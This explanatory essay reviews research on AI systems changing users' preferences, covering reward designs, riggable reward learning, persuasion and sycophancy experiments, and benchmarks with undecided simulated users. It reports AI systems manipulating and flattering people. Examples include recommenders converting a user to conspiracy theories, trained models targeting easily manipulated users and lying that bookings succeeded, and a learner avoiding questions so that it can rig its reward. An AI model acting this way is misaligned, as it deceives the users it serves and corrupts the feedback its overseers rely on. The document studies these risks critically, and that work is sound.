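The paper's main example is a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob scores each conspiracy recommendation at −100 and being left alone at 10. One recommendation turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further ones at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans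 three steps ahead converts him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble rules of this kind. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually add up engagement as it happens, which is close to adding up Bob's momentary scores. When chatbots are trained on human feedback, people usually score an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter people or hide things from them. A third method learns a reward function first, then trains a system to maximise it over long interactions. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out approving of his own unhealthy habits of thought, a chatbot trained this way will encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them. Retraining may not help, because he may still approve of them by then. The comparison between methods and rules depends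 on simplifying assumptions, and the examples are toy models with two or three states, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

They compare eight rules for whose judgment should count:

| Rule | Whose scores count | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | It can pay to change her early so that she gives higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influence can pay even in a single step |
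| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | It can lock in her first opinions or make her later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | It may permit little except doing nothing |
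| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push her away from that version |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become, each of whom must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

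Initial reward isn't safe, even though a system can't gain by changing scores it has already fixed. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that goes by his starting scores encourages him to write, which turns him into someone who dislikes poetry, and then keeps him at it even though he now scores every day of it at −10.

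Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives. A system that looks only two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait raises engagement today and destroys trust later, so only a system that looks far enough ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious, but what it allows depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If Ana would have found and rented A without the assistant, the rule excludes B, because her present self scores A at 10 and B at 6. If she would otherwise have stayed in a flat that both Anas score at 3, A and B are both acceptable, since each beats 3 on both sets of scores. The rule doesn't choose between them, because neither beats the other on both sets.

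Carroll and colleagues also give a general version of the weekend problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more. The mathematical description of her case, including the scores, is identical to Bob's. But many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. If a system could face either situation, any rule that uses only the mathematical description will get one of them wrong by that standard.

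One could reply that the description leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the two cases, but they think it will be very hard to include everything relevant in practice. They also say that their model has no direct way to express preferences about how one's own preferences change. Ana might have such preferences. On Friday she might rate being talked into B at −5 and finding out about B for herself at 3, which would give the two cases different numbers. But the persuaded Ana may not object to having been persuaded, so somebody still has to decide that Friday's ratings are the ones that count.

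### Learning processes that a system can rig

An assistant can also bias what it learns by choosing whom to ask, when to ask, or whether to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child who is unsure whether to be a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The child scores 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, because a banker's rewards are easier to get.

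Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. A child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, and in effect chooses a goal by choosing a parent. Even if asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet the penalty lowers the child's score whichever career is right.

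Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can shift what it should expect to learn. To rule this out, the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities, has to be the same whatever it does. In symbols, write h for a complete history of actions and observations, e(h) for the average reward function the process gives after h, and π for the system's policy. Then

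Σ P(h | π) e(h)

has to come out the same for every π, and this has to hold from any point along the way. In the child's case, the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the sum would be half of each whichever parent the child asked, and the process would be unriggable. Good evidence has the same property. An honest investigator may expect a test to change her estimate, but she can't expect it to change in a direction she could name beforehand.

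A system can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal so that it will want the other side to win. It is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the system will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world that the system can't change determine the reward function, and the system's questions only reveal those facts. Asking either parent is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree.

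They also tested simple learning systems in a small simulated grid, where collecting money was worth 10 points to a banker, collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said doctor if asked, and the system could predict this. It avoided them and went straight for the money. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it calculated its score as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, its score was −0.1. Ana's assistant could similarly avoid asking whether she minds stairs because it expects her answer to rule out the flats that are easiest to find.

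Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the system. A system told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write on a piece of paper in an hour can write one itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the paper if it is told instead to maximise the function that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on. For Ana, the standard becomes the scores she would have given if she had never used the assistant, which are 10 for A and 6 for B. The assistant then has no reason to persuade her. But if she would never have visited B's neighbourhood without the assistant's suggestion, the standard also ignores what she learned there.

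Preventing rigging would also require designers to settle a great deal in advance, because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that lets Ana correct its idea of her in October therefore has an opportunity to influence the correction. But Ana is still making up her mind, so losing the chance to correct the assistant seems worse for her than accepting the risk of rigging.

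### Asking people outside the future being judged

Christiano and colleagues don't expect their methods for getting honest answers from an AI to reveal subtle manipulation. A clever plan that works for reasons a person can't understand may look to her like chance. They would like an AI that could say whether something she disapproves of had influenced her, but they doubt that the approaches in their report can produce one. They suggest two ways to manage without such an AI.

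One approach is to separate the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it. If an AI's score depends on how pleased future people are with its work, making them easy to please may be simpler than doing the work. So an Ana from a different possible future, who never heard the sales pitch, would judge the future in which the assistant persuaded her. She would learn about the persuaded Ana's life by asking today's AI what it predicts. Since she values B at 6, the persuaded Ana's enthusiasm would not raise the assistant's score.

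Christiano and colleagues count it as a serious complication that the judge may not share the preferences of anyone in the future she is judging. In the weekend example, a judge who has never been to B's neighbourhood scores the flat at 6, although the woman living there loves it for good reasons. The proposal also needs a judge whom the AI hasn't influenced. If the AI can influence Ana in every future under consideration, moving the judge from one future to another doesn't protect her.

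### Comparing the versions who saw other advertisements

The other suggestion starts from a story about a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips and very carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

Before he watched that advertisement, he could have watched any of many others, and he didn't care which. Most of the versions of him that would have resulted from watching the others think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues propose giving weight to what these versions conclude on average, so that the one odd conclusion counts for little. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked or even notice that it was manipulative. The proposal assumes that influences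 are rarely manipulative unless somebody has carefully selected them for their effect.

This could separate Ana's two cases even though her scores are identical. Ana might spend any one of a thousand ordinary weekends in B's neighbourhood, with different weather, cafés and neighbours. If she would come home preferring B after 800 of them, her preference doesn't depend on anyone's careful choice of weekend. She might also have any one of a thousand conversations about flats. If she would end up preferring B only after the one the assistant chose, that preference is suspect. A weekend could fail the same test if she liked B only because the assistant had sent her there during a street festival.

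The result depends on which versions of Ana are compared. If they include all the Anas who stayed at home, even an ordinary weekend will look like manipulation, since nearly all of those Anas still prefer A. Christiano and colleagues compare only futures that look equally good to the person beforehand. If Ana would rather see B's neighbourhood before she decides, this restriction excludes the Anas who stayed at home. The restriction is sensible as long as she has a view about how to make up her mind. The method is also less reliable if manipulation is common. If every advertisement Ana could have seen came from a company selling flats like B, nearly all her possible selves would prefer B, so her own preference for B would match the average and the check would miss the manipulation.

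Christiano and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. Suppose people can reason well over the long run only in a certain kind of atmosphere, and slightly different air would slowly distort their reasoning without obvious symptoms. An AI that imagined many possible atmospheres would find that people in most of them reach strange conclusions, and that people breathing normal air are the exception. Averaging would then favour the strange conclusions. The comparison alone can't show whether an unusual condition produces an unusual answer because somebody chose it to manipulate people or because sound reasoning needs it.

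They respond by treating the average as a presumption that other arguments can overturn, such as the argument that normal air is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They deliberately don't favour whatever would have happened by default, because a default can include other people's manipulation. For Ana, this might mean giving extra weight to the versions of her who slept properly and talked to a friend, even if most versions did neither. This seems right, though somebody again has to specify the conditions for good reflection.

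The proposal is also hard for the AI to carry out. The AI may be able to predict what follows from its own possible actions, but it would also have to work out what an advertiser or a rival AI might have done instead. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if someone found a way to get honest answers.

### Where learning ends and manipulation begins

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It argues that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. A later answer should count if it reflects a well-formed preference. One argument for ignoring a change is that the system should follow the answers people gave when they considered all the information in front of them. Ana's weekend probably passes this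 test, but so might an evening of persuasion in which she carefully considered everything the assistant told her.

*Constructive Alignment* sets several limits on an AI system. The system may not shift a person's preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, add to the factual errors behind those preferences, or produce results she later rejects. It also shouldn't create conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

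In Ana's case, the limit on factual error is the most useful for distinguishing the persuasion from the weekend. If the assistant falsely told her that A's street was about to become a building site, the persuasion fails that limit and the weekend passes. If everything it told her was true, the remaining limits may not distinguish the two cases. With staying at home as the baseline, Ana's scores move by 6 + 8 = 14 points in both, so a cap on the size of the change doesn't distinguish them. The later Ana endorses B in both, so her endorsement doesn't either. A limit on the speed of change might rule out persuasion in a single evening, but it would allow the same persuasion spread over three months.

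The choice of baseline matters too, as it did when the assistant had to compare its plans with doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's present course reflects something like addiction or discrimination. The limits are a theoretical sketch that leaves the distance measures and tolerances open, and the paper accepts that somebody still has to make value judgments about which changes are improvements.

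It may help to ask how the influence came about as well as how large it was. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on B and suggests that Ana spend a weekend in B's neighbourhood during the street festival. Everything she sees there is real, but the assistant picked that weekend because it would make her want B, and would have picked a different one if that had worked better. A checker could ask whether the assistant would still have suggested a visit if it had expected her to come home preferring A, and whether she would still want B after hearing why it chose that date.

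Neither question gives a perfect test. Diana's trainer may nudge her only because it expects her to enjoy exercise afterwards, and she may be grateful for that. Some persuasion also works on people who know what the persuader is doing. But both questions concern the assistant's reasons and Ana's response to them, so a checker might answer them without first deciding which flat she wants. If he finds that the assistant steered her for the commission, he can penalize it even if she is happy in B. If he finds nothing wrong, he still has to choose between Friday's scores and Monday's. Most people would use Monday's if Ana had spent an honest weekend in the neighbourhood.

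## How far AI systems have been shown to change what people want

In the last example, which used invented numbers, an evening of persuasion raised Ana's score for flat B from 6 to 14. Researchers have found smaller changes in real people, and they often measured something other than what those people want.

An assistant helping Ana choose a flat could change her beliefs about how to get what she wants, for example by convincing her that the bus from flat B is reliable. It could get her to do something, such as pay a deposit. It could also change an attitude, so that she comes to like lively streets, or a lasting aim, so that she stops caring about living near her family. Only the last two are clearly changes in what she wants. If she has only learned about the bus, she still wants an easy commute, and she might pay a deposit under pressure without wanting the flat.

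### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The best evidence on attitudes comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

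The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them in advance for pay, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
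| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 or 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims closely predicted how far people's ratings moved.

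This makes it hard to say how much these people changed what they wanted. Someone who supports a policy after reading 37 claims about its effects may have the same aims as before but a new belief about how to achieve them. That could be learning, like Ana's weekend near flat B. But inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. So some of the shift is probably the same kind of error as Ana's yes to the painted wall, and a fact-checker could catch it.

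In September 2026, 2,782 of these people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

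### Giving away a pound

The fourth experiment measured a single charity donation. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

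About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. The AI got people to give more on the day, but there is no sign that it left them with a lasting wish to give. It may not have changed what they wanted on the day either. Its instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve, and people who already wanted to help children might give more after hearing that.

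The charity still kept the money. Similarly, if an assistant makes Ana keen on flat B only for the evening she signs the lease, it doesn't help her much that the enthusiasm fades by spring. But a pound is a small stake, and this experiment doesn't show that an AI could persuade people to sign a lease.

### Assistants that finish the sentence

People can also pick up an opinion from a tool meant only to help them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

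A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants who received biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views on these topics are closer to what a person wants than a belief about a bus is, but both teams measured them soon after the writing task.

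One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the ideas on the screen. They may be forming their opinions as they write, partly from the assistant's ideas, but it is equally possible that the assistant changed opinions they already had.

### Assistants that take the user's side

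A sycophantic assistant flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted their assistant more and rated its answers about 9% higher.

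Willingness to apologise is at least close to a want. But this experiment compared two assistants, so part of the difference may come from the less flattering one persuading people to apologise. Regression results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) give this some support. Compared with a control group, ordinary chats moved people who leaned either way back towards the middle, while more sycophantic chats had no clear effect. A sycophantic assistant may therefore do some of its harm by leaving people's first reactions unchanged.

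Longer use may change whom people want to talk to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that experiment, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk to ChatGPT every day, some of them about personal matters. According to the paper's full title, such support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen.

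These come closest to evidence of a change in a lasting aim, because whom someone confides in is a lasting part of their life. Not every long study finds an effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, who assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. In their updated report, neither assignment significantly affected the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

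### Moral judgments and values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each person discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

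Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. People didn't consistently change how severely they would punish the acts, so the new ratings may not have affected their related judgments much.

The chatbot pushed high and low ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people rate something twice, so the design makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from this drift. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check because the ratings there averaged between 5 and 6 to begin with and had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Still, only 26 people had any ratings that the chatbot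 tried to raise, so a larger replication would be more convincing.

An AI assistant can affect the values people report even when it has no position to argue for. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Most first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything or naming any values. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values.

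People who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). It was close to zero after the next task, which nobody did with an AI. This looks like a change in which values were on people's minds, and their aims probably stayed the same. But a checker who asked people what mattered to them just after the chat would have recorded the temporary answer.

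### What people regret

In most of these experiments, researchers built an assistant to influence people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in ordinary use. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers mostly counted conversations that could distort a person's judgment. For value judgments, these were conversations in which the user handed moral questions to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether her partner was toxic and accepting the answer. Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The count measures delegation, so it would include a user who got back the opinion she already held.

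The team also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,500, they found signs that a user had acted against her own values. Typically, she had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then regretted it because it didn't sound like her. In 0.048%, a user had adopted a distorted belief. They found no case of a user making a value judgment that was not true to her values.

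That last result is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and they regard their rates as probable lower limits. Longer transcripts wouldn't fully solve this, because people regret acting against values they still hold. If the AI had changed a user's values too, she would probably be content, like the persuaded Ana in flat B. Most users who took up distorted beliefs went on believing them.

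### Training on users' approval

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users rated the conversations flagged as risky more favourably than average, but those in which they had already acted against their values less favourably than average. Training a system on such ratings might therefore reward the risky behaviour, because most people rate a conversation before they have had time to regret it.

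In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from simulated users played by other language models. The trained models encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and falsely told others that their bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out harmful examples sometimes made the behaviour subtler. One model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling.

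No real people took part, so these experiments show what training can reward but don't measure any change in what people want. In a later test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a model to take over a user's judgment and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected among the answers using a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers it rated highest did not greatly change the share that took over the user's judgment. This result is milder than the earlier ones and somewhat reassuring, but the preference model had also learned to favour honest and harmless answers. Choosing among a finished model's answers is also a less severe test than retraining a model on raw approval.

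### How much a sceptic can claim

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that most of these effects are small or short-lived, and that people have always influenced one another. An AI restricted to human speed did no better than coached debaters, and most of the shift in policy attitudes disappeared within months. Psychologists could also change people's values before chatbots existed. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which other methods changed people's reported values by small to medium amounts, and one half-hour exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

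None of these experiments has shown that an AI gave people a new aim that they kept for months, so the sceptic seems to be right so far about lasting aims. But hardly any studies have followed people for that long. The ten-month follow-up concerned policy proposals, and the one on moral judgments stopped after about two weeks. We also don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation left a shift of 1.9 points and these shifts simply added together, seven conversations would leave a shift of about 13 points, as much as a single conversation produces on the day. But the later conversations might add nothing.

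The fact that an assistant's influence fades is less reassuring to someone who has to check its work, because people usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, when any influence is at or near its strongest.

Few of these researchers asked people whether they stood by a change once they knew how it had come about. The closest test is in the work on biased autocomplete. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, people's attitudes moved just as far when the experimenters explained the assistant's bias, either before or after the task. Those people may have considered the explanation and still agreed with their new opinion. But they were also unaware that their opinions had shifted, so they may have thought the explanation applied to somebody else. This makes it harder to rely on asking Ana whether she still wants flat B after she hears about the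 assistant's commission. She might say yes only because she doesn't believe the assistant influenced her.

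## How assistants are built and tested for users who have not made up their minds

To test whether an assistant serves people like Ana, a developer has to decide what counts as a correct answer. If Ana has no view about light when she starts looking, the answer key can't include one. Most tests avoid this problem by assuming that users know what they want and will say so if asked. In 2026 several research groups dropped that assumption, mostly by building artificial users that learn what they want while they talk to an assistant.

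### Wants that need an example or an explanation

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by what a shopper needs before she can form a preference about them. The three categories come from economists who study how buyers judge goods. A shopper can state a preference about a "search" feature as soon as somebody asks. She has to see some options first if it is an "experience" feature, and she needs an explanation first if it is a "credence" feature.

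For Ana, the rent is a search feature, because she knows what she can pay. Light is probably an experience feature, because she may not know how much she cares about it until she has stood in a dark kitchen and a bright one. The heating system could be a credence feature, because she can't tell from a photograph of a heat pump how it would affect her winter bills.

In the model, a user starts with preferences about only a few features. Questions can give her preferences about search features, examples about search or experience features, and explanations about search or credence features. An assistant that only asks questions will therefore never learn what light or heating she wants. Saracay and her co-authors assume for simplicity that one suitable example or explanation is always enough to give the user a preference, and that the preference then never changes.

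They tested the idea on 25 people, whom they recruited by word of mouth and asked to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and shoulder style, people could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. People went on to state a preference after 85% of their requests for examples and 75% of their requests for explanations. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't work from a fixed list of things to explain.

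The study shows that people differ in what they can say about a sweater without help, but it is weaker evidence that the help led them to form preferences. After the examples or explanation, people could only write a preference or choose "I don't care", even if they were still unsure. Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference and didn't ask again later. They also had no comparison group who answered the same question twice without help, so some people may have written something just because the form asked again.

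### A shopper with a purchase already in mind

Saracay's team also built a benchmark, CoShop, from records of what real people bought or how they rated films and books. A language model plays 100 artificial users for each of clothes, films and books. Each user's hidden target is the last item that one real person bought or rated at least four out of five, and the user's preferences are the features of that item. An assistant talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one based only on the features it has learned to care about, and the assistant succeeds if that item is the target.

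Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time on average when it received a full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the users instead. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with users who could answer any question, but 27.7% of the time with users who needed examples and explanations for some features. With this second group, none of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in clothes, films or books.

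Stronger models have come out since, so how these models failed is probably more informative than their scores. None of the five models volunteered technical explanations, so their users never formed a preference about any credence feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

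Some of the difficulty comes from CoShop's use of purchase statistics to assign features to categories. If somebody bought red clothes much more often than the catalogue would predict, colour is a search feature for the artificial user based on that person. Rare values usually count as credence features. For books, this made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 users. As a result, none of them could name an author they wanted to read until an assistant had explained something, though real readers usually can without help.

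The hidden target is a bigger limitation, because only one of the 37,570 items in CoShop's clothes catalogue is correct for each user. The real customer might have been just as happy with a similar sweater, or happier, so a low score doesn't show that an assistant would disappoint real shoppers. GPT-5.2's fall from 57.0% to 27.7% is better evidence of a weakness, because the targets were the same in both conditions.

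### Three other ways to score an undecided user

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, use artificial users to train assistants as well as to test them. They take an existing story, article or drawing and have a language model list its specific features, then make the list vaguer in stages, so that "a cat" might become "a pet" and then "an animal". The artificial user starts with only the vague version. Once it knows it wants a pet in the story, a draft with a cat makes it realise that it wants a cat. The assistant earns a point for each realisation and loses up to one point for a long reply.

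*ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants on shopping and travel booking. Some of its artificial users' preferences are unspoken, some are flexible, and some are impossible to meet, so the assistant has to negotiate. Others are "triggered", meaning the user forms them only when the assistant mentions something relevant.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had real people design their own feeds for the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. About half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what the posts should be like. The others wrote a second description using written guidance. Everyone then rated posts from both of their feeds and said which they preferred.

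| Study | Users | What counted as success | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Artificial users built from 300 stories, articles and drawings, and 75 real writers | How many hidden features the artificial user discovered; how the real writers rated the experience | In creative writing, training raised one small model's discovery score to 45.2, compared with 39.0 for prompting alone |
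| *ACCORD* | Artificial users in 200 scenarios | How many of the user's preferences the purchase or booking met | The best model met every preference in 29.1% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks |
| Popowski and colleagues | 400 real people | Which of their own two feeds people preferred | 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred their first feed and 23% had no preference |

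The artificial users have a definite answer key even when they are supposed to be undecided. One shopper in *ACCORD* wants protein powder in a 19-serving pack. This is a triggered preference, which the shopper supposedly doesn't have until the assistant mentions that size. But the language model playing the shopper has the preference in its instructions from the start, with a note to reveal it only if the assistant mentions the size. An assistant that never mentions the size still loses marks for buying a different one, even though the shopper, according to the story, never formed the preference.

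In the shopping tasks, assistants' average scores on triggered preferences were between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on ordinary unspoken ones. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both shopping and travel. Its travel results don't support this, because three of the five models did at least as well on triggered preferences as on preferences that were impossible to meet.

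Kim and her co-authors acknowledge that their users have something definite to find. They say they model discovery, not construction, so an assistant can bring up only what the user is already disposed to want and can't lead the user to want something new. Like the designers of assistance games, they guarantee determinacy and independence by how they set up the user.

Training an assistant on users whose wants never change provides a clear score, but it can't teach the assistant to avoid manipulating people. The assistant earns points by making suggestions until one matches what the user already wants. If it does the same with Ana, who has no view about light, she may accept its third suggestion because it sounds sensible.

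The real writers' ratings don't rule this out. Of the people who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with special instructions. If the 75 writers were divided equally among the three, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some writers said the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking". They may have been right, but someone who has just adopted a suggestion could easily have the same impression. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, but the task took about 15 minutes on average, which gave people little time to change their minds.

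The feed study is the best of these for judging what real people want, because nobody gave the participants a target. The written guidance made little difference. Of the people who received it, 33% preferred their second feed, 28% preferred their first and 37% had no preference. The interview therefore seems to have added something that a second attempt at writing did not.

It is less clear whether the interview uncovered people's preferences or helped create them. When the interviewer asked, one sports fan said it was essential for updates to be factual. He later preferred the resulting feed because the other one had too many opinions. Fans' opinions may have annoyed him for years, or the question may have made him notice them. Popowski's team report that people often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and accept that suggestions shape preferences.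 People may also have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and favoured it because of that effort.

### Scoring an answer without a hidden target

Testing an assistant on real users requires a standard that doesn't depend on a target. Four obvious ones are whether a person gives the same answer when asked again, whether she gives it when the question is reworded, whether she later endorses the result, and whether she regrets it. Each tests something useful, but an assistant could satisfy any of them by changing what the person wants.

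If Ana says on Monday that she needs four hours of sun and says the same on Friday, her first answer may have been more than a guess. A retest mainly tests determinacy, which is sensible given how often annotators score similar items differently. But the assistant could begin every message that week with "Since you need four hours of sun", and by Friday Ana would repeat the number because it was familiar. She would then have a stable view, but that wouldn't show she had one on Monday. It would help to record her first answer before the assistant mentions light, and to have someone else repeat the question.

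Rewording the question also tests determinacy and part of independence, because it can show whether a particular phrase produced the answer. Suppose a checker asks Ana to choose between the same two flats, using four different wordings. If she tossed a coin each time, the chance of four matching answers would be 12.5% (2 × 0.5⁴). Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that she isn't choosing at random, but it doesn't show where her view came from. If an assistant had taught her the rule "never rent anything with less than three hours of sun", she would answer consistently however the question was worded. The checker also has to decide what counts as rewording. "Shaded in the afternoon" and "cool in summer" might describe the same flat, but the second phrase gives Ana a new reason to like it.

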